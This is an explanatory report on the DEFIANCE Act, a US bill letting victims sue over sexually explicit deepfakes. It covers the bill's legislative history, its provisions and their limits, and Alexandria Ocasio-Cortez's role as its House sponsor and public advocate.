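# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's sponsorship of the DEFIANCE Act and what it shows about her influence

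## The bill, the congresswoman and how Congress handles a bill

The DEFIANCE Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would let people sue those who make or spread sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Its full name is the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, leads it in the House of Representatives, and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, leads it in the Senate. The Senate passed versions of it in July 2024 and on 13 January 2026, but the House has never voted on either. The current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027.

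### Sexually explicit deepfakes

A sexually explicit deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI or other software. It is nonconsensual when the person shown did not agree to it. The bill's term is "digital forgery", and its opening findings, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), the official transcript of floor proceedings in Congress, describe two common methods. In one, software pastes a person's face onto a body that is nude or engaged in sex. The body may be another person's or artificial. In the other, software removes the clothing from a person in an ordinary photograph. According to the findings, hundreds of apps can now do this work quickly for a user with no technical knowledge.

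Nobody knows very well how common the abuse is. Probably the most usable recent figure for the United States comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children and technology, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the fall of 2025. It found that 18% had made AI pornography or knew someone who had. Of that group, 63% said the images showed themselves or people they knew, or about 11% of all the teenagers surveyed. These figures measure how close teenagers are to the practice. They can't be converted into a number of victims, because many classmates of one boy who made such images could all answer yes, and some of the images may show people who agreed to them.

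Few studies have tried to count victims directly, and their results don't agree with the rest of the evidence. Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, surveyed 557 American teenagers, and 36.3% reported that somebody had made a sexualized AI image without consent. But 55.3% of the same teenagers said they had made at least one image with "nudification" software, whereas Common Sense Media found that 11% of boys and 4% of girls had made AI pornography. Differences in wording could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Steel also presents the study as exploratory, so a second survey needs to confirm the victim figure before it can be treated as strong evidence.

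Supporters of the bill often cite another number. In *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024), Ocasio-Cortez's office quoted her as saying that 96% of deepfake videos circulating online are nonconsensual pornography. Because this is a share of videos, it shows what people use the technology for but not how many people it has hurt.

### Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez

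Ocasio-Cortez represents New York's 14th congressional district, which covers parts of the Bronx and Queens. She won the seat in 2018, when she was 29 and had never held elected office. Her harder contest was the Democratic primary, in which she beat Joseph Crowley. He had been in Congress for almost twenty years and chaired the House Democratic Caucus, and many in Washington expected him to lead the party in the House one day. She calls herself a democratic socialist, which puts her on the left of her party. She has said publicly that deepfake makers have targeted her.

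### How a bill moves through Congress

A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Each bill has one sponsor, the member who introduces it. Other members can add their names as cosponsors, either on the day of introduction ("original" cosponsors) or later. Cosponsorship signals support to colleagues and voters but need not involve any work on the bill. For example, two of the eight cosponsors of Durbin's 2024 Senate version signed on after the Senate had passed it, according to the status file at govinfo (2024), the federal government's site for official documents.

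Members of Congress can introduce bills only in their own chamber, so when a proposal has backers in both, a senator and a representative each introduce the same or nearly the same text. These companion bills have separate numbers and sponsors. The current DEFIANCE Act is S. 1837 in the Senate, sponsored by Durbin, and H.R. 3562 in the House, sponsored by Ocasio-Cortez. The Senate passed S. 1837 in January 2026.

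The texts of companion bills can also come to differ. The Congressional Research Service, which analyses legislation for Congress, classed the two 2024 bills as identical. The Senate then replaced the whole text of its bill before passing it, while the House bill stayed as Ocasio-Cortez had introduced it.

After introduction, a bill is referred to the committee that handles its subject, which for the DEFIANCE Act is the Judiciary Committee in each chamber. Most bills go no further. A committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full chamber, but the chair decides which bills the committee considers and does not have to explain ignoring one. The Senate bypassed this stage both times by agreeing, with no senator objecting, to remove the bill from its committee.

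When a bill that has passed the Senate reaches the House, the Speaker, who presides over the House and leads its majority party, can send it to a committee or leave it "held at the desk". A bill held at the desk is not in any committee, and the House could take it up directly if its leaders wished. Ocasio-Cortez's DEFIANCE Act is in the House Judiciary Committee, while Durbin's Senate-passed version is held at the desk. If the House passed Durbin's bill unchanged, it would go straight to the president, whereas Ocasio-Cortez's would have to pass the Senate first.

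Whether either gets a vote depends mostly on the Speaker. Bills usually reach the House floor in one of two ways, both controlled by the leadership. The Rules Committee, which the Speaker's party dominates, can set terms for debate, after which the bill needs a simple majority to pass. Or the leadership can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", a fast procedure for measures with wide support, which allows forty minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority. Members can bypass the leadership with a discharge petition, which brings a bill out of committee if 218 of them, a majority of the full House, sign. Otherwise, the Speaker and the committee chairs decide what comes to a vote, a power political scientists call agenda control.

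All House Democrats belong to the Democratic caucus, which chooses the party's leaders and decides which Democrats sit on which committees. (The Republican equivalent is called a conference.) Republicans have held the House majority, with Mike Johnson of Louisiana as Speaker, since the DEFIANCE Act was introduced, so no Democrat, however popular in the caucus, has been able to schedule a vote on it.

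Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses, even if one chamber has passed it. Supporters then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number, and both chambers start from the beginning. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Members who have lost or are retiring still vote in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the end of the Congress. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future tells supporters on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that the period before the House breaks in December is their last chance before they have to "start all over", which describes the rule correctly.

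### The record from 2024 to 2026

Four bills have carried the name DEFIANCE Act, one in each chamber in each of two Congresses. Durbin introduced the first Senate bill, S. 3696, on 30 January 2024, and Ocasio-Cortez followed with H.R. 7569 on 6 March. *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), a page from ProPublica's database of bills, gives that date for the House bill, and govinfo shows the bill going to committee the same day. Her office announced in a press release dated 7 March that she was introducing it "today", which is a day late. The present bills, the second attempt, date from 21 May 2025.

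The two Senate passages are also easy to confuse. The transcript in the Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024) confirms that the first took place on 23 July 2024. The official status file classes it as a voice vote, in which senators call out together and the clerk records no names. The second, in January 2026, was by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. Neither had a roll call. The Lobby News' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a third-party tracker, nonetheless lists 143 votes for S. 1837 and 147 against, in a chamber of 100 members. These are the first and last page numbers of the debate in the Congressional Record, S143 to S147, listed by mistake as a vote count.

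When Durbin, the bill's Senate sponsor, asked the Senate to pass S. 1837 on 13 January 2026, he mistakenly said that Ocasio-Cortez's measure was bipartisan "as it passed the House of Representatives". The House had not passed it. Her 2024 bill never moved beyond referral to committee, and in the same speech Durbin urged the House to take the bill up quickly, which would make little sense if it had already passed there. He may have meant only that the House bill had cosponsors from both parties, which is true. The U.S. Congress' *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images And Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2025* (2025), the House text as Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, lists eleven original cosponsors, six of them Republicans.

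On 17 November 2026, CBS News's *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* described the bill as stalled. The latest status comes from Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page on an independent site that tracks members' positions. On 2 December, the page still listed the bill at the House desk, without a vote.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2024 | Durbin introduces S. 3696 in the Senate | govinfo |
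| 6 March 2024 | Ocasio-Cortez introduces H.R. 7569 in the House; it goes to the Judiciary Committee | ProPublica |
| 23 July 2024 | The Senate amends S. 3696 and passes it by voice vote | Congressional Record; govinfo |
| 24 July 2024 | S. 3696 reaches the House and stays at the desk | govinfo |
| 3 January 2025 | The 118th Congress ends and both bills lapse | Constitutional end of term |
| 21 May 2025 | Ocasio-Cortez introduces H.R. 3562 in the House; Durbin introduces S. 1837 in the Senate | U.S. Congress; The Lobby News |
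| 13 January 2026 | The Senate passes S. 1837 by unanimous consent; it reaches the House and stays at the desk | Congressional Record; The Lobby News |
| 2 December 2026 | The House has still not voted | Semblen |

In January 2026, the Senate passed Durbin's version of the DEFIANCE Act. The Independent, a British newspaper, read this as a sign of Ocasio-Cortez's growing influence among Democrats, though she has no vote in the Senate and her own bill has been in a House committee since May 2025.

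## What the DEFIANCE Act would let a victim do

The DEFIANCE Act would rewrite one section of existing federal law, *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* (title 15, section 6851 of the U.S. Code). Congress created the section when it renewed the Violence Against Women Act. Since October 2022, it has let people sue in federal court, for money or a court order, someone who disclosed their intimate images without consent. Victims already use it. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana found that a woman suing under the section was likely to win when it considered a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the defendant during the case.

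The 2022 law does not mention images made or altered with software, and whether it covers them is "not settled", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Congress has since used separate terms for real intimate images and for forgeries in a criminal law, which suggests that it regards them as different things. But the same law defines a forgery as a type of intimate image, which suggests the opposite. Durbin therefore overstated the problem a little when, according to the Congressional Record, he told the Senate in January 2026 that victims currently have "no civil legal remedy". They may have a claim under the 2022 law, and some have one under state law.

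The bill would remove the doubt by explicitly adding forgeries to the section. Fight for the Future (2024) called it "a smart expansion of an existing law". It is an expansion because, for real images, the law already provides access to federal courts, the basic sum of $150,000 and the list of exceptions.

### What counts as a digital forgery

S. 1837, the text the Senate passed, sets three conditions for an "intimate digital forgery". The image must falsely represent either the person or whatever makes the picture intimate, such as a nude body that isn't hers. Someone must have created it with software, AI or other technological means, which includes altering a real photograph. And a reasonable person viewing it as a whole must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction", so the bill doesn't cover a cartoon or a clumsy collage.

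The bill takes its definition of "intimate" from the 2022 law. The image must show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or a post-pubescent female nipple, sexual fluids depicted in certain ways, or sexually explicit conduct. Durbin complained in his January speech that AI can show someone "in lingerie or other exposed positions", but a fake of a woman in lingerie would usually not qualify.

The victim must also be identifiable by face, by another feature such as a birthmark, or from information displayed with the image, which could be just a name in a caption.

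Under S. 1837, neither a "fake" label nor the context changes whether an image counts as a forgery. Without this rule, a defendant could argue that the image wasn't a forgery because no reasonable person who saw the label would think it was real. The reason for the rule, according to the bill's findings, is that labels don't reduce the harm. A girl whose classmates pass around a realistic nude of her is humiliated even if they all know an app made it.

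### Bringing a claim

The person shown can sue in a federal district court. For a victim who is under 18, incapacitated or dead, a guardian, a relative or someone the court approves can sue instead, though never the defendant. The victim must show that the defendant knowingly did at least one of these things:

- made the forgery, or possessed it, intending to disclose it;
- disclosed it, which under the 2022 definition includes transferring it to one other person;
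- asked for it and received it;
- made it with no intention of disclosing it, but knowing that this harmed the victim or was reasonably likely to, or recklessly disregarding the fact.

The 2026 text covers requests more narrowly than the version the Senate passed in 2024, which applied to anyone who "solicited" a forgery (as quoted in Rosen's 2025 law-review note, *Deepfakes and Intimate Partner Violence*). Under the 2026 text, a person who asks for a forgery and gets nothing isn't liable. Someone who only looks at a forgery, or who keeps an unrequested copy and doesn't plan to show it to anyone, isn't liable either.

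In every case the victim must also prove that the defendant knew she had not consented, or recklessly disregarded whether she had. Reckless disregard usually means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022). Carelessness isn't enough, so someone who honestly believes he is sharing ordinary pornography with a willing performer has a defence. But he can't rely on her consent to the making of the image, because that doesn't establish consent to its disclosure. The conduct must also have some link to interstate commerce, which use of the internet would normally supply.

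A victim who wins can recover either her actual losses or liquidated damages, a sum fixed by the law that requires no proof of loss. That sum is $150,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted in relation to an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the victim, or if the forgery directly caused someone else to do any of these to her. The bill's wording fixes both amounts, although Aikey (2026), in the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, describes them as "up to" $150,000 and $250,000.

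Actual losses include any profit the defendant made. To establish that profit, the victim needs to prove only the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant has to prove any deductions. This option would probably matter most against someone who runs a website that makes money. Either way, the victim can also recover her lawyers' fees.

The court can also award punitive damages and order the defendant to delete or destroy the forgery, whereas the 2022 law mentions only orders to stop displaying or disclosing an image. Punitive damages and the $250,000 tier seem to have come from the Senate, since Rosen found neither in the House bill that Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2024.

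Suing over a humiliating image risks drawing more attention to it, so the bill says the judge may allow a pseudonym, seal documents or keep the images in the court's custody. Rosen objects that "may" gives the judge too much discretion, and that victims who can't be sure of anonymity might never sue. Rosen proposes that courts grant such requests unless they find a credible reason to refuse, which would be a small change to the text.

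The victim has ten years to sue, counted from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or from her 18th birthday, whichever is later.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the bill is in force by March 2027. A boy uses an app to turn a photograph of a 15-year-old classmate, born on 1 June 2011, into a realistic nude. Another pupil hears about it and asks for a copy, which the boy sends. Both know she never agreed to any of this, and she finds out the same week.

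Both boys would be liable, the first for making and disclosing the forgery and the second for asking for it and receiving it, even though neither put it on a public site. The natural reading is that she could recover $150,000 from each, or $300,000 in total, plus her lawyers' fees, because each boy committed his own violation. But the bill sets out what a person may recover "in a civil action" and does not specify whether the sum multiplies with the number of defendants, so a court might have to decide.

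If the maker produced the image as part of a campaign of harassment, he would owe $250,000 and the total would be $400,000. The same would be true if his image directly caused other pupils to harass her, even if he took no part in the harassment.

Her parents could sue at once on her behalf. The deadline would be 1 June 2039, her 28th birthday, because ten years from her 18th birthday is later than ten years from discovery, which would end in March 2037.

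If the maker had refused to hand over the image, the pupil who asked for it would not be liable. The maker would still be liable if he knew, or recklessly disregarded, that making it was likely to harm the victim. A third pupil who glanced at it on a friend's phone would not be liable.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, and why the bill is not a ban

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image online, whether real or forged. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. If the victim is a minor, they must show an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

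| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | DEFIANCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since May 2025 | Passed by the Senate only |
| Who starts a case | Federal prosecutors; the Federal Trade Commission against platforms | The victim |
| Conduct covered | Publishing, or threatening to publish | Making, disclosing, asking for and receiving, or possessing with intent to disclose |
| Consequence for the offender | A fine and up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; less for threats involving forgeries | $150,000 or $250,000, or actual losses; fees, punitive damages, court orders |
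| Removal | Platform must act within 48 hours of a request | Court can order the defendant to delete |

The DEFIANCE Act would cover both boys in the school case, the one who asked for the picture and the one who made it. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the boy who asked commits no offence, and the maker might not either, because the Act doesn't define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could take the word to mean making something generally known, which a message to one person does not do. Because the victim is 15, federal laws on child sexual exploitation might apply instead.

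A man who tells his former girlfriend that he will release a fake video unless she comes back to him commits a crime under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the DEFIANCE Act has no provision on threats. Rosen considers this a serious omission, since the bill's findings list extortion among the uses of forgeries. Durbin's office replied that a threat is evidence of intent to disclose, so the victim could sue the man for possessing the video with that intent. But if he is bluffing and has no video, she has no claim under the bill.

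The DEFIANCE Act would affect someone who forges a deepfake only if a victim finds and sues him. It would not create a crime or outlaw any app, so calling it a "ban" on deepfakes is inaccurate. Its closest provision to a ban is a court order to delete an image, which would bind only the defendant in that case. Bloomberg Government's *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns*, a commentary that favours the bill, contrasts it with the law in South Korea, where making, possessing or even viewing such images can lead to prison.

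Durbin's office chose a civil bill partly for tactical reasons. A Senate Judiciary Committee aide told Rosen that it would probably meet less resistance than a criminal one.

### Platforms

The sharpest objection to the bill in Congress was about websites' liability. When Durbin first asked the Senate to pass it, on 12 June 2024, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, objected that it was "overly broad in scope" (*Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696*, Congressional Record, 2024). She feared that platforms would face many lawsuits over forgeries they hosted unknowingly, even if they tried in good faith to remove them. Durbin answered that the bill created no liability for tech platforms and that no defendant could lose a case without having acted knowingly or recklessly.

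His second point is right, and it settles her worry about platforms that host forgeries unknowingly. His first point is weaker, because the current text applies to "any person" who commits one of the listed acts and does not exempt companies. A platform that left a forgery up after the victim complained in writing could hardly claim it didn't know.

Section 230 of the Communications Act would probably protect an online service that carried a victim's image, because it generally prevents courts from holding a service liable for content that somebody else provided. S. 1837 doesn't mention Section 230. The Congressional Research Service, writing about the 2022 law that the bill amends, thought a court could well give effect to both that law and Section 230, so that victims could sue those who created an image but not the services that carried it. It thought a court was less likely to treat the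 2022 law as overriding the immunity.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, counts this as a merit because, in Semblen's summary, a law aimed at people who make and spread the images gives platforms no reason to suppress lawful speech. But this design also leaves a victim whose forger is out of reach with no claim under the bill against the company still showing the image.

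Supporters of the bill rarely mention that Section 230 also protects users of online services. A pupil who forwards someone else's forgery has "disclosed" it under the bill's definition, but he could argue that Section 230 protects him because he only passed on another person's content. If courts accepted that argument, much of the liability for disclosure would disappear, and claims would succeed mainly against the people who made the images. An explicit sentence on Section 230 would settle the question, but it might also reduce support for the bill.

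AI companies differ from hosts because their systems generate the image. In January 2026, Durbin told the Senate that users of the platform X were getting its chatbot Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, and that under the bill victims could sue those responsible for "such reckless misconduct". That is hard to reconcile with his assurance in 2024, unless he was distinguishing between hosting a forgery and making one. The distinction is reasonable, since Section 230 covers only content that comes from someone else. But a victim would still have to prove that the company "knowingly produced" an image of her, and the bill gives no guidance on how to do that when a machine handled the request and perhaps no employee saw it.

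### Defendants who are anonymous, poor or underage

A victim can't collect damages from someone she can't identify. Filing a suit would let her use subpoenas, orders that compel platforms and internet providers to hand over information about an account. But Aikey points out that this information may lead only to a foreign address or a public Wi-Fi network, after the victim has spent a good deal on lawyers. Aikey warns that without a way to trace forgeries, the bill's remedies could remain "largely symbolic".

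Aikey proposes putting hidden data in AI-generated images to link each one to a user's account, and requiring identity checks for tools that can make realistic sexual images. Companies would disclose this information only under a subpoena or court order. Neither proposal is in the bill, and someone running freely available software on their own computer would probably avoid both.

The objection is weaker when the victim has a good idea who did it, as often happens in a school or after a relationship ends. Rosen quotes the deepfake researcher Henry Ajder as saying the vast majority of people using these tools "want to target people they know". If so, the bill would help least against anonymous accounts that post fakes of celebrities and politicians, including Ocasio-Cortez herself.

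A defendant's lack of money is harder to get around. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when he has nothing to pay with, and a $150,000 award against him is worth very little. The right to recover legal fees doesn't help, because he can't pay those either. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor whose work Rosen discusses, prefers criminal law partly because the state can punish a man who has no assets. The state also has better means of finding out what he did, and the victim doesn't have to pay for the case. Under the DEFIANCE Act, she could still get a court order requiring a penniless defendant to delete the images, and the court could punish him if he disobeyed.

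Many defendants would be children. The bill sets no minimum age and no lower sum for minors, so a 15-year-old could face the same $150,000 claim as a 40-year-old. Few teenagers could pay, and whether their parents would have to depends largely on state law. The Judiciary Committee aide told Rosen that one worry about broad criminal laws was that children can easily get these tools without understanding the harm they do. A lawsuit would not give a child a criminal record, but a fixed sum meant to deter adults is poorly suited to a 15-year-old, and judges or juries may look for ways to avoid imposing it.

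### Free speech and satire

Sexual images of adults are protected speech in the United States unless they are legally obscene, and many deepfakes are not obscene. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and most such laws fail. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

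The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, expected the DEFIANCE Act to be one of the rare exceptions. In a letter endorsing the version then before the Senate, it argued that forgeries severely harm victims and silence them, since many withdraw from public life. It considered the bill narrow enough because a defendant must act knowingly and at least recklessly disregard the lack of consent, and because the bill contains exceptions. But according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the group also signed a letter to the Senate objecting to the removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the signatories feared people would use to take down lawful speech.

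State court rulings offer some support for the Act against a free-speech challenge. The Congressional Research Service found that by April 2022, the highest courts of five states had rejected such challenges to laws against sharing real intimate images, four of them after applying strict scrutiny. The courts relied on features that the DEFIANCE Act mostly shares, such as a requirement about the defendant's state of mind and an exception for matters of public concern.

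But those laws protected people's privacy in real images, and a forgery reveals nothing true about anyone's body. The government would therefore have to rely more on the damage to victims' reputation and mental health. It would also have to defend liability for making an image that nobody else ever sees, which is probably the part of the bill most vulnerable to legal challenge. In that case, the Senate text requires that the maker knew of or recklessly disregarded the harm, a condition Rosen did not find in Ocasio-Cortez's 2024 bill.

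The bill has no exception for satire as such. A senator couldn't sue under it over a cartoon of her naked, because nobody could mistake the cartoon for a photograph, but a photorealistic nude of her would be a digital forgery even with "PARODY" printed across it. Its maker would have to rely on the exception for "a matter of public concern or public interest". The Supreme Court defines public concern broadly, as anything fairly related to a political, social or other concern of the community. An image that made a point about the senator's conduct in office might therefore qualify, but one that only showed her naked probably wouldn't.

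## What sponsoring the bill meant and what Ocasio-Cortez did

Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the DEFIANCE Act in two successive Congresses and has pressed colleagues to support it. She is probably its best-known advocate in Congress. There is little public evidence that she wrote it, and the Senate passed Durbin's version in January 2026. People who call it "her bill" may mean that she wrote it, introduced it, won support for it or speaks for it in public, and those claims aren't equally true.

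### Who wrote the text

Members of Congress seldom write bills alone. Their staff, outside groups and the lawyers each chamber employs to draft legislation do much of the work, and a member can introduce a bill without having written any of it.

The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, a national nonprofit that Omny Miranda Martone founded and runs, has the best claim of any outside group to credit for the DEFIANCE Act. In *The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to address and prevent nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), the group says that many victims had come to it with their stories. In June 2023 it published an open letter, signed by sixty organisations, asking Congress to act. It credits that pressure and the January 2024 news about deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift with pushing Congress to move. It also says it "worked with victims and Congress to write" the bill.

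Other people back up this claim, which matters because an advocacy group has reasons to exaggerate its part in a popular bill. Axios, a news site, reported in May 2025 that Martone's organisation had helped write the bill. Ocasio-Cortez called Martone "essential in crafting and advocating for this legislation" at a press conference on 22 January 2026, which her office transcribed in *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates in Calling to Pass DEFIANCE* (2026). None of them specified which provisions the association contributed.

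In a statement published on 30 January 2024, the association thanked Senators Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley for "working with us to draft this legislation". The statement doesn't mention Ocasio-Cortez. Durbin introduced the Senate bill that same day, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced hers five weeks later, in March. The Congressional Research Service classed the two bills as identical, so the text she introduced had apparently been public since January.

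She may still have contributed to the text. Her staff could have worked on it beforehand, and a statement about a Senate bill might well leave out a House member. But the Senate bill came first, and the people who say they helped write it thanked senators for it, so the original text more likely came from Durbin's side.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The most substantial change between the bill Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2024 and the one she and Durbin introduced in May 2025 concerns people who receive a forgery. In 2024 the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez quoted her as saying that victims could sue those who "produced, distributed, or received digital forgeries". *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee, Durbin, Graham Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Legislation* (2025), also from her office, describes a bill that covers people who "solicit and receive" one.

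If her 2024 description was exact, the change is important, because a pupil who opened a group chat and found a fake nude of a classmate would have "received" it, while under the current text he would be liable only if he had asked for it. But press releases are weak evidence of legal wording. On the same day in March 2024, the Sexual Violence Prevention Association's *The DEFIANCE Act, a bipartisan bill* (2024) described the House bill as reaching people who "create, distribute, or solicit" deepfakes and did not mention receiving them.

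The bill's central term also changed. The 2024 House text defined a "digital forgery", according to *Introduced Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024), a page in Digital Policy Alert's technology law database. S. 1837 defines an "intimate digital forgery". This is probably a clarification, since the bill was about sexual images from the start.

Some of the revision happened in the Senate. When Durbin first asked the Senate to pass the bill, on 12 June 2024, he wanted to replace the original text with a substitute that the Congressional Record lists under his name and that of Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. Lummis blocked that request, but the Senate replaced the text six weeks later. The punitive damages and the $250,000 tier seem to have come from the Senate. They are among the bill's most valuable provisions for a victim, so whoever negotiated them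 deserves a fair share of the credit for what the bill would do.

### Introducing the House bill

Ocasio-Cortez introduced both House bills. The first, in 2024, had four Democratic and four Republican cosponsors. Her Republican partner on the second, in 2025, was Laurel Lee of Florida, who had not been among the original eight. Both women call Lee the "co-lead", an informal title, but formally she is a cosponsor.

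Reporters often blur these roles. Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026), published the day after the Senate vote, described Ocasio-Cortez as "a co-sponsor of the DEFIANCE Act". That is inaccurate for both bills, because she is the sponsor of H.R. 3562 and has no formal role in S. 1837.

It would probably make little difference to a victim which of the two bills became law, since the offices of Ocasio-Cortez and Durbin describe them in almost the same words. The Senate has already passed Durbin's bill, S. 1837, so the quickest way for Ocasio-Cortez to get what she wants is for the House to pass it too. The new law would then carry his bill's number and list him as its sponsor.

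### Her experience as a target

Ocasio-Cortez has spoken about this abuse from experience since at least April 2024, when *Rolling Stone* published an interview in which she discussed sexual deepfakes of herself. The Hill's *‘This is sexual violence’* (2024) reported that she called such images "sexual violence" in a video some weeks later.

In a June 2024 Senate speech, Durbin quoted Ocasio-Cortez as saying "There's a shock to seeing images of yourself that someone could think are real." He added that the experience had brought back earlier trauma and that the images stayed in her thoughts. She also described deepfakes as a way of "digitizing violent humiliation". Durbin repeated the quotation about shock in January 2026, when he asked the Senate to pass S. 1837.

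At the press conference nine days after that vote, she spoke as a survivor of sexual assault. She argued that people make these images for the same reasons others commit physical assault, "power, domination, and humiliation", so the harm is real even though the images are fake. The bill's rule on "fake" labels is based on the same idea.

Her testimony is good evidence of the harm, though it says less about whether a right to sue would repair it.

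Ocasio-Cortez usually moves quickly from her own case to other people's. In a post that Axios quoted in January 2026, she wrote that "it's not just actresses" and that more and more teenage girls were becoming victims. At the press conference she introduced Francesca Mani, who was 14 when classmates at her New Jersey high school made deepfakes of her. This is sensible politics, since voters may have much more sympathy for a schoolgirl than for a politician who complains about what people post online.

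Her statistics were weaker than her testimony. She told the press conference that over 90% of all AI-generated deepfake images were nonconsensual pornography. In 2024 she had given a figure of 96% for videos, which seems to come from a 2019 study that Durbin's office also cites. That study predates the apps that now produce most of the images, and it can't support a claim about all deepfake images. She also said that one in eight teenagers has a friend who has been targeted, and then that any pupil in middle or high school "most likely" knows a victim, but if the first figure is right, most pupils don't.

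Users asked Grok to generate nonconsensual images of Ocasio-Cortez in January 2026, according to *‘They sold my pain for clicks’*, an article by Panetta and Mithani for the news outlet The 19th. This is the reporters' statement, not a quotation from her. They also noted that no speaker at the press conference, including Ocasio-Cortez, mentioned Grok or X. Durbin had attacked both by name in the Senate the week before. The omission may have been deliberate, since it kept the event focused on the victims and away from Elon Musk, but she did not give that reason there.

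### The public campaign

Ocasio-Cortez's clearest role has been as the bill's public face. When members of both chambers reintroduced it on the same day in May 2025, The Hill's headline was *Ocasio-Cortez reintroduces bill to empower AI deepfake victims* (2025), although the article also named Lee, Durbin and Graham.

Ocasio-Cortez shares the role with Paris Hilton, the businesswoman and media personality, whose former boyfriend leaked an intimate video of her when she was 19. Hilton says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her have circulated online. She appeared with Ocasio-Cortez and Lee in January 2026 and returned in November. CBS News reported that she reminded lawmakers then that she had asked them to act at the Capitol ten months earlier. *Capitol Lens* (Williams, 2026), a photo feature in the congressional newspaper Roll Call, shows Hilton and Ocasio-Cortez holding the second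 news conference.

Publicity of this kind keeps reporters asking about a bill that the House could otherwise ignore without consequence, though it doesn't advance the bill by itself. Few members of Congress can attract as much of it as Ocasio-Cortez.

### Her work for votes in the House

The earliest well-documented event in Ocasio-Cortez's campaign among colleagues is a roundtable on 10 September 2024, seven weeks after the Senate passed the first bill. The Democratic Women's Caucus, an organisation of Democratic women in the House, hosted it. Ocasio-Cortez led the discussion with Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat from Massachusetts, according to the caucus's *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, DWC Policy Co-Chair Ayanna Pressley* (2024). The participants included Martone and the actor Sophia Bush, an executive producer of *Another Body*, a documentary about deepfake abuse.

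Ocasio-Cortez said afterwards that the Bipartisan Women's Caucus had also come together for the event, and that she was working with both parties to get the bill to the president. The caucus's account doesn't name any Republican who attended. The roundtable probably did more to inform and motivate Democrats, whose caucus had already endorsed the bill in March, than to win over Republicans, who controlled the House floor.

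By January 2026 Ocasio-Cortez had more visible Republican support. Lee stood beside her as co-lead at a press conference, and several other Republican women came. Ocasio-Cortez said there that she had had "positive and encouraging conversations" with Speaker Johnson, and asked him to hold a vote as quickly as possible. This is only her account of the talks, but it fits Panetta and Mithani's report that Johnson spoke favourably of the bill to The Independent that month, after the Senate vote. House Republican leaders, however, didn't answer when a reporter for the conservative Washington Examiner asked them for comment.

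She also tried to make the bill easy for Republicans to pass. When asked whether she would attend a signing ceremony at Donald Trump's White House, she said she would put aside any differences to stand up for survivors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC* (2026). For a Democrat with her following on the left, that was a real offer, though making it risked little before the House had voted.

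In the same interview, she said the first attempt had failed because the bill passed "at the end of 2024", very close to the end of the term, just as supporters were making breakthroughs. But the Senate had passed it on 23 July, with more than five months of the Congress left. Although an election took up much of that time, the House had longer to act than her answer suggests.

She said little about the technology companies. She told the Examiner that supporters had dealt sufficiently with the concerns people raised about the 2024 bill and that, after discussions, they were "OK on that front". She didn't name a company or point to a change in the text. She might have partly meant the narrower wording on people who receive forgeries, but that would help individual users more than platforms.

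Lee gave a fuller explanation at the press conference, saying that the bill lets victims sue the person who makes or distributes a deepfake, but not the technology company through which that person shares it, and that it leaves Section 230 alone (Norwood News, *AOC, Paris Hilton Call for Passage of Bill Offering Right to Sue*, 2026). The article printed "Section 230" as "Section 2". If the bill does leave Section 230 alone, the companies may have been content mainly because it never threatened the protection they care about most. Axios had also noted in May 2025 that the bill didn't go after the industry's liability shield. At the time, a member of Ocasio-Cortez's staff called the bill "a first step" and "one tool in the toolkit".

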